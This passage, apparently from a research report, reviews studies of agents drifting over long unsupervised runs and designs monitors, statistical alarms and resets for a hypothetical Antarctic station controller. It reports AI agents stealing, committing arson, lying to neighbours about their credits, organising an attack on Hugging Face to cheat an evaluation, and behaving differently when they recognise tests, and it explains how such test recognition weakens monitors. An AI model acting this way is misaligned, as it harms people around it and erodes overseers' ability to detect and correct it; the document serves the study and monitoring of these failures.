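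### From steps to years

In these benchmarks, a step is usually one completed task followed by a memory update. At one lesson a night, the 800 tasks in the longest run by Zhao and colleagues would take about 2.2 years, or far less if the planner learned from every decision. On the nightly schedule, the 269 household tasks would take about nine months, and the sharp early rise in compliance would end within the first winter.

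Counting steps does not measure how old the information is. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that used an outdated postcode from its memory although the current email contained the correction. The simulated home in the benchmarks does not wear out over the course of the tasks. At the station, a lesson from the first year about how much energy heating uses is based on a battery that has since lost capacity. Nobody will send a correction, so the planner would have to notice that the lesson no longer applies.

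The tests also separate the agent's memory, its actions and the scoring of its work, which would affect one another at the station. Researchers usually test a frozen copy of the memory, so a bad decision in the test doesn't enter the store or damage the surroundings. An outside judge with fixed rules scores the results. In ReasoningBank, by contrast, the agent assesses its own work before deciding what to store, and a lone agent would have no other judge. If its lessons changed its view of what counts as success, they would also change which lessons it kept. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a complete record of an agent's updates can still miss this kind of drift, because the criterion for choosing the updates may have shifted.

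The early rise is the best-supported result, since it appeared in seven models and two kinds of environment. Within its first few dozen tasks, an agent that relies on its own lessons would probably become more ready to act. What happens later is much less certain. The evidence is limited to plateaus that last a few hundred tasks, one longer run with a slow rise, and one sudden collapse after a refund.

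## Agents observed while running for days or weeks without direction

A few projects have let agents run for days or weeks and recorded what they did. These runs resemble the Antarctic station more than the memory experiments do, but they are harder to interpret because the agent and its surroundings both change.

### Ten agents in a town

The most detailed record comes from Emergence World, a simulated town that the company Emergence AI built to study agents over long periods. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each run for 15 days with ten agents. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models. All five towns had the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources.

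The agents acted through more than 120 tools, for things like walking to the library, sending messages or voting at the town hall. Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also steal credits, punch a neighbour or set fire to a building. The rules prohibited all these actions, and the description of each tool for them repeated that using it was illegal. But the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, which every agent needed.

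Each agent kept an event log, a diary and a list of its relationships. It could also write convictions into a part of its prompt called the "soul", which took priority over the rest of the prompt. This left room for real drift, since an agent could adopt a new value and then reread it every turn. But the software rebuilt the whole prompt each turn, so the bans on violence and theft could not drop out of a summary as rules did in the compaction experiments.

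Nobody directed the agents from day to day, but each had a role with a long-term aim. The "risk researcher", for example, was supposed to take risks that the others avoided. Other programs based on language models ran the town hall, wrote a daily newspaper and reviewed the agents' blogs and code.

The table combines the survival figures with the crime counts (punches, thefts and fires) from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account of the study.

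| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crimes continued to the end |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | Crimes rose steeply, then levelled off |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All agents died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All agents died in about four days |

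The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed anyone, but they failed to do what they needed to survive. At a lone station, the same failure would end the wind record.

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times but report the figures from one representative run per town. They say the general outcome was consistent across runs, though the numbers varied.

### Straight lines and plateaus

In the Gemini town, the total number of crimes rose in a nearly straight line, which means that the rate stayed nearly constant, at about 46 crimes a day (683/15). The agents therefore did not drift, and the rising total is not a sign of deterioration, because a cumulative count can never fall. The Grok town also averaged about 46 crimes a day (183/4), but its total was lower because its agents died sooner.

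A second set of figures shows a rise in flagged actions, but not necessarily in crime. The researchers had a language model classify each of the 70,489 actions in the five towns as a violation or not. In the Gemini town, it flagged an average of 37 actions a day over the first eight dates in the log and 80 a day over the last nine. The classifier also counted failed attempts and mentions of past crimes, such as an agent noting in its memory that it had stolen credits. After two weeks of theft, agents had more past crimes to mention, so the flags could have doubled even if the crime rate stayed the same. Even a real rise in crime could have happened without any change in the agents' dispositions, because they had more and more to retaliate for.

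In the mixed town, the count levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the agents may have developed some restraint. Emergence AI links the plateau to the deaths of seven agents, which is a simpler explanation. Two agents running on Gemini, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper breaks down by agent, so losing even one of them could have flattened the line. (The paper's total of 237 does not match the company's 352, so the exact figures for this town are uncertain.)

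After its relationships and the town's government had broken down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary it called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The prompt had told the agents that their ultimate goal was to live, explore and thrive, so this is the closest the study came to an agent abandoning its goal. But this was one vote in one run, and nobody had measured how often the same model would vote that way at the start, so the vote cannot show that Mira had changed.

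### Did a peaceful agent learn to steal?

Emergence AI also argues that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, took up theft and intimidation when they lived with other models. The evidence comes from one agent, Kade, which took 1,826 actions in the Claude town without breaking any rules. It took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and committed three violations, all on the tenth day. By then another agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole its credits twice. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", in which an agent's conduct moves towards the norms of those around it.

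Kade's record alone is weak evidence. If Kade had been equally likely to commit a violation at every action in both towns, the chance of all three falling in the mixed town would have been

(4,122/5,948)³ ≈ 0.33.

Pooling the results for all the Claude agents gives a firmer comparison. The mixed town had one other, Lovely, which committed no violations in 4,046 actions, so the pair had three in 8,168. The ten agents in the Claude town had none. If they were all about as active as Kade, they took about 18,000 actions between them, and the chance falls to

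(8,168/26,428)³ ≈ 0.03.

The calculation overstates the evidence that the towns differed because it treats the three violations as independent, when they all belonged to one quarrel. If the quarrel counts as a single event, the chance that it would fall in the mixed town is 31%, or 18% if the agents in the Claude town were twice as active as assumed.

Even if there is a real difference between the towns, it need not be drift. Nobody in the Claude town burned anything down, so Kade never faced an arsonist there. It may have been disposed from the first day to retaliate against anyone who burned its home twice, just as the CoinRun agents were already disposed to run right before anyone moved the coin. Kade also committed no more violations, even though Flora set 12 buildings on fire on the twelfth day, which suggests that its dispositions had not changed permanently.

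Grok agents changed in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town but 0.44% in the mixed town (10 of 2,277). Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of a law-abiding majority, although elsewhere they describe the same town's majority as violent.

Retaliation could explain the figures even if the agents themselves had not changed. On the first day in the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, which punched back within a minute, and similar chains of revenge continued throughout the run. In the mixed town, most of Blackbox's neighbours used other models and may have been less inclined to hit back. Roles also differed between the averages, because the Grok town's average includes Anchor, whose role called for "physical confrontations", while in the mixed town a Gemini agent had that role. Akkil and colleagues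 found that the model mattered more than the role in at least one case, since the risk researcher committed violations in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok.

### Lies that began in the second week

The Claude town had no crimes but more confirmed deception than any other. The classifier flagged 29 statements as deceptive, and the researchers checked them against the town's records. In 18 cases, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when the ledger showed it still had some. The other 11 came from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the population would react. A lie told to five neighbours counted as five flags, so the 29 flags represent only about six episodes.

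All the flags came from the last eight of the 17 dates in the log. Six episodes on random dates would all fall in that period about 1% of the time ((8/17)⁶ ≈ 0.011). This figure overstates the evidence, because one episode may have prompted another and because a pattern chosen after seeing the data looks less likely to arise by chance than it was. Still, the timing is better evidence of change than the crime counts are.

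It is not clear what changed. The agents' memories now held more than a week of competition for grants, which could have made them more willing to lie. Or they may have been willing from the start but had little reason to lie until credits ran short. The experiments may also have been a response to laws the agents had passed, which rewarded attempts to test public claims. The study did not put agents with early memories into the later situations, so it cannot show whether the agents had become more willing to lie or had only met new reasons to do so.

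### Phrases that spread through a group

In September 2026 Emergence AI published a second study, of eight towns. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes how the agents developed their own expressions. In one town they began to call independent reviewers "cold hands". In another, "the ledger remembers" became a warning that past actions would count against an agent. Agents used this phrase more than 5,000 times, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). Nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

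These phrases were absent at the start and became routine, so the agents' behaviour clearly changed. What they read may have changed rather than their dispositions, since an agent whose neighbours all use a phrase will see it constantly. If the phrase disappeared once an agent had a fresh context and an empty memory, the change would resemble the shift in tone that Ding and colleagues found in long programming sessions.

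Baronchelli points out that each town ran only once, which shows that such language can arise but not how reliably it does. He and his colleagues had earlier found that groups of language-model agents could develop a bias that no member had alone, so a lone agent may not develop as these groups did. The station's planner has no neighbours to copy, though it could pick up a private shorthand from its own notes. SmarterArticles reports that the researchers could not at first understand much of the conversation in the towns, and a returning crew might likewise find five years of the planner's notes hard to read.

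Shared conventions can also help agents to abandon their tasks together. Baronchelli describes an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into agents that found a shared message board while OpenAI was evaluating them. The agents worked out rules for sharing files and managing resources, and some of them used the board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hoping to cheat on an evaluation. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their assigned task but joined in because helping the group seemed useful. The conventions made the attack easier to organise but did not cause it.

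### Agents with no task

If the station's research programme closed in its second year, the planner might have nothing left to do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested how agents behave without a task, running six models three times each for ten cycles per run. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note that became its input for the next. It also had a lasting memory and could message a human operator, who replied but did not normally start a conversation.

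Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents invented a project and worked through it. One running on o3 studied how ants find food, designed a search algorithm in which a "negative pheromone" marks places to avoid, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. Others ran experiments on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it reread its notes instead and treated the failed prediction as a discovery. The remaining agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

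| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the six models each followed the same pattern in every run. If the patterns were unrelated to the models, that many models would be this consistent only about 1% of the time. Szeider had set the models to vary their wording very little, which probably made repeated runs more alike. But this can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 had one of the lowest settings for variation and showed all three patterns.

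Szeider's project-builders set themselves tasks immediately, and the philosophers began examining their own nature just as quickly. The models therefore seem to have already had these tendencies, which appeared once nobody gave them work. Ten cycles are too few to show whether an agent would keep to its pattern for years or switch to another. The operator's replies also influenced some runs. For example, the operator told the Gemini agent that its purpose was free exploration, and the agent then based its view of itself on that answer. The Sonnet agents sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, compared with 0.7 for o3.

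At an idle station, the choice of model might matter more than anything that happens there later. A planner that filled its memory with philosophy would do little harm at first, but one that invented projects could use battery power on them.

### Months of operation with people nearby

AI Village, a project of AI Digest, gives a group of language-model agents a shared goal and lets them work with ordinary websites and software. On 20 October 2025, the project's 202nd day, it gave them the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could.

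The agents spent three days building a tool to show people which benefits they could claim. After their attempt to promote it on Reddit was blocked, they emailed more than 50 charities and other organisations, none of which replied. On the last day they got stuck in a loop, trying to correct two spaces of indentation in a file they could not upload, according to a summary that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for AI Digest's website. The loop resembles the breakdowns of the simulated vending businesses. It probably reflects the agents' skill with software more than their goals, since they were still trying to finish the assigned job.

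Two hundred days is much longer than the 15 in Emergence World, but the agents did not run around the clock. They worked three hours a day until 22 October and four hours a day after that. At three hours a day, 200 days amount to 600 hours of work, or 25 days of continuous running.

The group of agents also changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 joined on 22 October, and Grok 4 left a week later. If the village behaved differently in November than in September, the new member could be the reason, even if the other agents had not changed. People also gave the agents new goals from time to time, so a change in what they pursued would often have been the result of an instruction. At the station, both the model and the assigned goal would stay the same for five years.

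All these runs also involve few decisions. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town, and the Antarctic controller, which makes a decision every minute, would make that many in less than three days. Five years is about 122 times as long as the Emergence World study.

### An observation that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether Kade's thefts came from drift or from a fixed disposition responding to new events. They would need copies of Kade's memory from the first and tenth days, and would start many new agents from each copy. Every agent would get the same factual account of the fires and the same encounter with Flora. If the first-day agents stole as often as the tenth-day agents, the disposition to retaliate was there all along. If the tenth-day agents stole much more often, something Kade had written in its diary, relationship list or "soul" must have caused the difference.

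A single trial each of a first-day agent and a tenth-day agent would prove little. If 10% of first-day agents stole and 30% of tenth-day agents did, the researchers would need about 60 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a similar method for office assistants, but they asked each copy fixed questions, whereas here the copies would have to act.

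Researchers could also move tenth-day copies of Kade into the peaceful Claude town. A copy that only retaliates would have nothing to retaliate against, while one that had learned a general habit of stealing might rob a harmless neighbour. This test would take longer, because at Kade's rate in the mixed town of one violation in 1,374 actions, a copy would still have a 5% chance of committing none in 4,122 actions. It would need to behave well for as long as Kade's entire stay in the mixed town before the researchers could be reasonably confident that it had not kept the habit.

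## Detecting drift when nobody reads the reports

Researchers would have to run the tests on Kade's copies themselves, but the Antarctic controller would need a program that tests it every night and acts on the result without asking anybody. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats the monitoring of a deployed language model as statistical process control, which factories use to detect changes in a production line. A program scores the system's work, records how the scores normally vary, and raises an alarm when they move away from that pattern and stay away.

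### Building the monitor

The station's operators first write, say, 10,000 test situations and store them where the agent cannot read them. Each night a script draws 100 at random and runs them on a temporary copy of the agent with its current weights and notes. It then deletes the copy, so the agent neither remembers the tests nor learns from them. Some situations should call for restraint, because the memory experiments showed that ordinary work can make an agent less cautious.

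The operators also need to run the original agent on the tests and count how often it breaks a rule, to get a baseline. The few hundred situations imagined earlier would not be enough. If the agent breaks a rule in 1% of 300 tests, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 1.5%. With 10,000 tests, the standard error is 0.1 points.

The baseline has to come from before deployment, because drift can begin immediately. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models on keeping track of things like warehouse stock over 100 turns. The models got about 60% of answers right in the first five turns, but about 10% after turn 20. An alarm that used the opening turns as its baseline would have counted part of the collapse as normal.

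A judge then decides whether each answer broke a rule. For some tests, the judge can be a few lines of code that check whether the radio is still on. Other tests need a language model as judge, which is the most common way to monitor drift in language-model applications, according to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026). The operators freeze the judge's weights and instructions.

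A statistical alarm adds up the verdicts over many nights and triggers an automatic response. Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of a feature as possible responses. The station can use only those that a script can carry out, such as stopping the nightly weight updates. Just warning the agent may achieve little. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) added a drift alert to prompts that invited bad behaviour from six language models. The models became somewhat less likely to make things up, but the other three kinds of behaviour tested barely changed overall.

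The controller makes 1,440 decisions a day, so 100 tests would add about 7% to its work.

### An alarm that adds up evidence

An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tests will have about one violation a night, and one that does so in 2% will have about two. Chance varies both figures by one or more, so a single night cannot tell them apart. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, combines the evidence from many nights. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. After every test, the program updates a running total W:

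W ← max(0, W + ℓ), where ℓ = ln(probability of this result after the change / probability before it).

If the alarm is set to detect a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 2%, a violation is twice as likely after the change as before, so it adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to the total. A pass is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ −0.010. On an average night before the change, one violation and 99 passes lower the total by 0.31. After the change, two violations and 98 passes raise it by 0.39. The total never goes below zero, so years of good behaviour do not delay a later alarm.

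The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold, which the operators set at the logarithm of the number of tests they want between false alarms. One false alarm in ten years, at 100 tests a day, means one in 365,000 tests and a threshold of 12.8. The average delay is then roughly

delay ≈ ln(tests between false alarms) / information per test.

The information per test is the average amount that each test adds to the total after the change. Here it is 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039, so the delay is about 3,300 tests, or 33 days. When false alarms have to be rare, no other procedure can detect the change much sooner. The table gives the delay for other changes, with the alarm tuned to each.

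| Violation rate rises from 1% to | Tests before the alarm | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 11,700 | 117 |
| 2% | 3,300 | 33 |
| 5% | 310 | 3 |
| 10% | 90 | 1 |

Accepting one false alarm a year instead of one every ten years would shorten the delay only from 33 days to 27. The number of tests matters far more. Running ten a night instead of 100 would lengthen the delay to about nine months.

These figures assume that the rate jumps overnight. With an alarm tuned to 2%, the total tends to climb only once the rate passes 1.44%. If the rate rises steadily from 1% to 2% over a year, it passes 1.44% on day 162, and the alarm goes off around day 277. If the same rise takes five years, the alarm goes off after nearly three. Both alarm times assume that the total moves at its average speed, and chance would usually make them earlier. Damage also builds up more slowly in the five-year case, since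 the rate has reached only about 1.6% when the alarm goes off.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the script gave the agent the same 100 situations every night and got the same answers, a month of testing would provide little more evidence than one night. Drawing each night's situations from a large pool reduces this problem.

A monitor that used only data from the agent's live work would be much weaker. In Şenol's simulations, accuracy had to drop by about 0.5 for an alarm on a single 100-turn dialogue to detect the change within 33 turns 80% of the time. Pooling six dialogues reduced the detectable drop to 0.2, and pooling 18 reduced it to 0.1. The station has only one controller, but it can run as many test copies as its power supply allows.

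### Should the judge learn?

Even a steady judge makes mistakes, and these delay the alarm. If the judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, the rise in violations from 1% to 2% of answers raises the share it flags only from 1.8% to 2.6%. Detecting the rise then takes 82 days instead of 33.

A judge that learns alongside the agent can hide the change completely. The controller in an earlier example began to count estimated wind readings as recorded ones. A judge trained on the station's recent logs would be exposed to the same usage and might learn to accept it. If the agent's violations doubled from 1% to 2% of tests while the judge's detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, the judge would still catch violations in 0.8% of tests.

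A frozen judge has the opposite fault. Once the batteries have worn out, the agent may be right to stop heating the wind instrument at 35% charge instead of 20%, but a judge still using 20% would report a violation every cold night.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same dilemma in a simulation. Five agents repeatedly asked one another questions from a list of 50. Forty of the questions had permanent answers, and ten had answers that changed as the world did. A monitor summarised the group's answers in one number at each step. When it compared later readings with a fixed early period, it repeatedly raised alarms about agents that were only learning. A moving baseline of the latest 200 readings avoided most of these alarms.

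The researchers then had one agent gradually replace its answers with a meaningless phrase, until it did so 75% of the time. When the switch took ten steps, the moving baseline detected it. When the switch took 800 steps, the baseline moved with the readings, which stayed mostly within its limits even though the other agents ended up less accurate. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

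A moving baseline can miss steady drift. Suppose a reading climbs by the same amount at every step and is compared with the average of the last 200 readings. The latest reading is always above that average by about half the climb across the window. But a steeper climb also spreads those 200 readings out, raising their standard deviation in the same proportion. The latest reading is therefore about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, however steep the climb. With limits at two or three standard deviations, a steady climb would never set off the alarm by itself.

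The station can avoid part of the dilemma by sorting its tests. Some have a right answer that should never change, such as leaving the radio on or stopping when a visitor asks, and a frozen judge with a fixed baseline suits these. When the right answer depends on how worn the equipment is, the judge can score results instead. For example, it can simulate the agent's plan with the battery's current capacity and check whether the battery would last the night. After several years, neither kind of judge can be trusted with the remaining questions, such as whether an estimated reading counts as a record.

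### What to watch

Summary statistics of an agent's answers can stay the same while something important changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but begins to do so for different reasons. Consistency is also an unreliable guide. In Şenol's dialogues, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 while the similarity of its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Şenol suggests that a model which has adopted a wrong picture of the stock can reason from it coherently every time. Tests with known right answers would expose this error, which a check for steady, fluent answers would miss.

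Tool use is easy to record and can reveal faults that do not show in the agent's answers. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system that flags any tool that fails in more than 20% of its calls and any job that uses more than three times the usual amount of text. However, these counts do not identify the cause of a change. A rise in heater commands could result from drift, a failing heater or a cold winter.

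Stored memories are harder to judge, since an accurate note can still mislead the agent that reads it. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), neither the wording of a note nor its relevance to the task shows whether it will change what the agent does. The direct test is to replay the task with the note neutralised and see whether the agent acts differently. That is too slow for a system that must respond at once, so *DriftGuard* trains a small model on the results of these replays to predict which notes are risky. A station with idle hours at night could run some replays then instead of relying only on the model's predictions.

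Comparing the agent with its original version helps in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the tests. A script could give both of them tonight's readings and note where their choices differ. To measure such differences, Helm and colleagues put the same M questions to each agent several times, convert every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and average the repeats. The distance between two agents is then

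D = ‖X̄ − X̄′‖ / M,

where X̄ and X̄′ are the two tables of averages. A large distance does not show which agent is right, because the original knows nothing about the worn batteries. But the script could also run the two mixed versions, one with the old weights and current notes and the other with the current weights and old notes, to find out where the difference comes from.

A monitor could also check whether the parts of the system still influence one another. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, measure how much each message helps to predict the next. When they swapped messages for others from the same conversation, the measure fell by 87% to 92%. The measure needs no labelled examples and might show that a planner had stopped using its notes. They say it is not yet a validated detector, since they have not tested its false-alarm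 rate or its detection delay.

### Reading internal activity

An agent's dispositions might show in its network before they show in its conduct. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's internal activity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outlines the method. It starts from a description of a trait in ordinary words, and compares the model's activity when it shows the trait with its activity when it does not. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

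v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it).

A monitor can then measure how far new activity extends along the direction v and send the result to an alarm. According to the textbook, further training can shift a model's traits in unwanted ways, and a station's monitor should catch this kind of change.

Measuring a trait with a fixed vector suits a planner with frozen weights better than one that keeps training, because training can change how the network represents the trait. The old vector would then measure something else. Recomputing the vector every month would solve that problem, but the measure could then drift with the agent, as a judge that keeps learning does.

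*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to translate a model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions become more informative.

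The need for such tools is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports concern that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors of internal activity in production, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough for a primary line of defence. Anthropic also has staff who can investigate an alarm, which the station lacks. A persona vector could reasonably prompt extra tests at the station, but letting it trigger a reset without other evidence would be risky.

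### The Agent Stability Index

Some designs combine many measurements into one score. The best example is the Agent Stability Index, which Abhishek Rath proposed in *Agent Drift*. It has 12 components in four groups, each on a scale where 1 means perfect stability.

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similar answers to equivalent requests; similar reasoning steps; confidence that matches accuracy |
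| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agent picks; their order; their settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; keeping to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers; new kinds of error; how often people step in |

The index averages the components in each group, weights those averages and adds them up. It covers a window of 50 interactions at a time and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

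*Agent Drift* reports that task success was 87.3% among stable systems and 50.6% among drifting ones, a relative fall of 42%. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from running agents. The simulation's assumptions determined how drift affected success, so the 42% is not evidence of how far a working agent would decline or how well the index would detect that decline.

The index would also work poorly at the station. Four of its 12 components, which carry 32% of the weight, require other agents or people. If the software gave those four perfect scores, the other eight would have to average less than 0.63 to bring the index below 0.75. Averaging also hides sharp changes, because a single component falling from 1 to 0 would lower the index by at most 0.10. An agent could therefore change one habit completely without triggering an alarm.

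A separate alarm for each rule avoids this and delays detection only slightly. Twelve CUSUM alarms that each gave one false alarm in ten years would together give one about every ten months. Raising each threshold by ln 12 ≈ 2.5 would restore the ten-year interval for the whole set. A rise from 1% to 2% in any one rule would then take 39 days to detect instead of 33, provided each rule had its own 100 tests a night.

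### Springdrift and the trouble with automatic gates

A monitor needs trustworthy records, and Springdrift is a detailed design for keeping them. The system stores the agent's experiences, facts, tasks and decisions in append-only files, so an investigator can trace any fact back to when the agent stored it. A backup process saves the complete state every five minutes, and supervising processes restart any component that crashes. At the start of each cycle, the agent also receives a short summary of its condition, including the time, its recent success rate and any overdue jobs.

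Brady ran one copy of the system for 23 days, and it was in use on 19 of them. It recovered from 714 language-model timeouts without manual help. Its records took up 41 megabytes, a rate that would produce only about 3.3 gigabytes in five years. In one episode, the agent detected that its record of the previous day's work was missing and wrote a bug report, which led to repairs. Brady presents five such episodes as illustrations, not as proof that the design works in general. The system includes a detector for drift in the agent's character, but he describes it as "implemented but not evaluated".

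A faulty monitor can block an agent that is working properly. On 5 April 2026, a bug caused the filter that checked the agent's replies before delivery to reject every one, even single-word acknowledgements. The operator found and fixed the bug. Nobody could have done this at the station, so a sound agent would have remained blocked.

Automatic responses could make such a fault worse. Another part of Springdrift looks for warning signs, including repeated rejections, and can respond by lowering all the rejection thresholds by 15%. Five such cuts would take a threshold from 0.55 to 0.24, making the filter reject even more. The station could guard against this by testing the judge every night on a few answers that the operators had marked as good or bad before they left. If the judge got these wrong, the script would ignore its other verdicts.

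Brady also points out that Springdrift infers the agent's condition from failed tools, rejected replies and similar signs, so it would miss a problem that produced none of them.

### When the agent recognises a test

Tests reveal little about an agent that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, their translations of its internal activity showed that it sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. A judge that read only the model's replies would have missed this belief, though the finding does not prove that the belief improved its behaviour.

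Detection slows even if the agent recognises only some of the tests. Suppose its violation rate has risen from 1% to 2%, but it recognises half of the tests and keeps to its old rate in those. The measured rate rises only to 1.5%, and detection takes 117 days instead of 33. If the agent recognised every test, the alarm would never go off.

An agent can behave differently in a test without intending to deceive anyone. If a test describes a summer afternoon in the middle of the polar night, the agent might sensibly treat it as a sensor fault. The script could build more convincing tests by taking a real night from the station's logs and changing one detail, such as adding a message from a visitor. The operators would have to write the rules for such changes in advance, including the right response.

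Some rules, such as keeping the radio on, need no staged tests because a few lines of code can check every real decision. These decisions can also be compared with test results. If the agent left the radio on in 99% of tests but in only 90% of similar real situations, the gap would suggest either that it recognised the tests or that the tests were unrealistic.

The agent also must not learn from its test results. The late o3 checkpoint studied by Højmark and colleagues became much more honest when it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty. An agent that learned from its test scores could likewise get better at the tests without behaving better outside them.

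### Forecasting the fifth year from the first months

Before the link fails, operators would like to know how the agent will behave in its fifth year. Extending a line through the first test results is not very informative. With 100 tests a day and a violation rate of 1%, uncertainty in the slope after two months produces a standard error of about 13.5 percentage points when the line is extended five years. An agent heading for a violation rate of 10% would be hard to tell from a stable one. After a year of tests, the error falls to 0.9 points.

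Even that assumes drift happens at a constant rate. The network features that Soubki and colleagues tracked levelled off after a few updates, while the customer-service agent with the refund lesson seemed stable for 50 rounds and then changed suddenly. In the *Agent Drift* simulation, tests of fewer than 50 turns caught only a quarter of the cases that eventually drifted.

Researchers have looked for early signs that might do better than a trend line. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes a score for conversations that move away from what the user wanted. The score correlates with human ratings at more than 0.82 and detects drift earlier than standard measures of word overlap, but it can only detect drift that has begun, not forecast it. Şenol tested whether several measures gave warning before accuracy fell, and none did so reliably across models. One measure, which compared each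 model with a copy that had no access to its own earlier replies, separated later failures from successes with a score of 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The operators could instead run the agent through several simulated years before they ship it. If each decision took one second, the 2.6 million decisions of a five-year run would take about a month, and running 100 copies in parallel would show how much the outcomes varied. These runs would probably expose memories that fill up with one kind of lesson, and flaws in the reward that the agent takes a long time to discover. They would not reveal drift caused by anything the simulator left out, such as an unfamiliar fault in the batteries.

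## Resets and rollbacks

If the Antarctic controller's drift alarm goes off in the third winter, a script can stop the nightly learning, but the drifted weights and notes remain. To undo the drift, the script has to replace some of the agent's state with an older copy. It can do this on a fixed schedule or when an alarm goes off. The theory of fixed schedules comes from research on software aging.

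### When a planned restart pays

The two-stage model of software aging, in which a program becomes liable to fail before it fails, goes back to Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs. In 1995 they used it to weigh the cost of planned restarts against the higher cost of failures. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, generalised the model and derived the average cost per day. If the program is liable to fail from the start and restarts take no time, their formula reduces to

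C(T) = [aF(T) + b(1 − F(T))] / ∫₀ᵀ (1 − F(t)) dt,

where T is the interval between planned restarts, F(t) is the probability that the program fails within t days of a restart, a is the cost of a failure and b the cost of a restart. The top line is the average cost of one cycle, and the bottom line is its average length.

If the program fails at a constant rate λ, the formula becomes λ(a − b) + λb/F(T). This falls as T grows, so the best policy is never to restart. Dohi and colleagues proved that restarting after a set time is the best policy only if the failure rate rises with time since the last restart.

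Suppose the failure rate of the station's software rises in proportion to the time since its last restart, so that the chance of running t days without a failure is exp(−(t/300)²). (This is a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 300 days.) A failure costs ten times as much as a restart. The table gives long-run averages for five years, with the total cost measured in restarts.

| Planned restart | Failures | Restarts | Total cost |
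|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.9 | 0 | 69 |
| Every 200 days | 3.8 | 6.7 | 44 |
| Every 101 days | 2.0 | 17 | 37 |
| Every 50 days | 1.0 | 36 | 46 |
| Every 20 days | 0.4 | 91 | 95 |

The best interval between restarts is about 101 days, which cuts the cost by 46%. Halving or doubling it raises the cost by only a fifth to a quarter, but restarting every 20 days costs more than never restarting.

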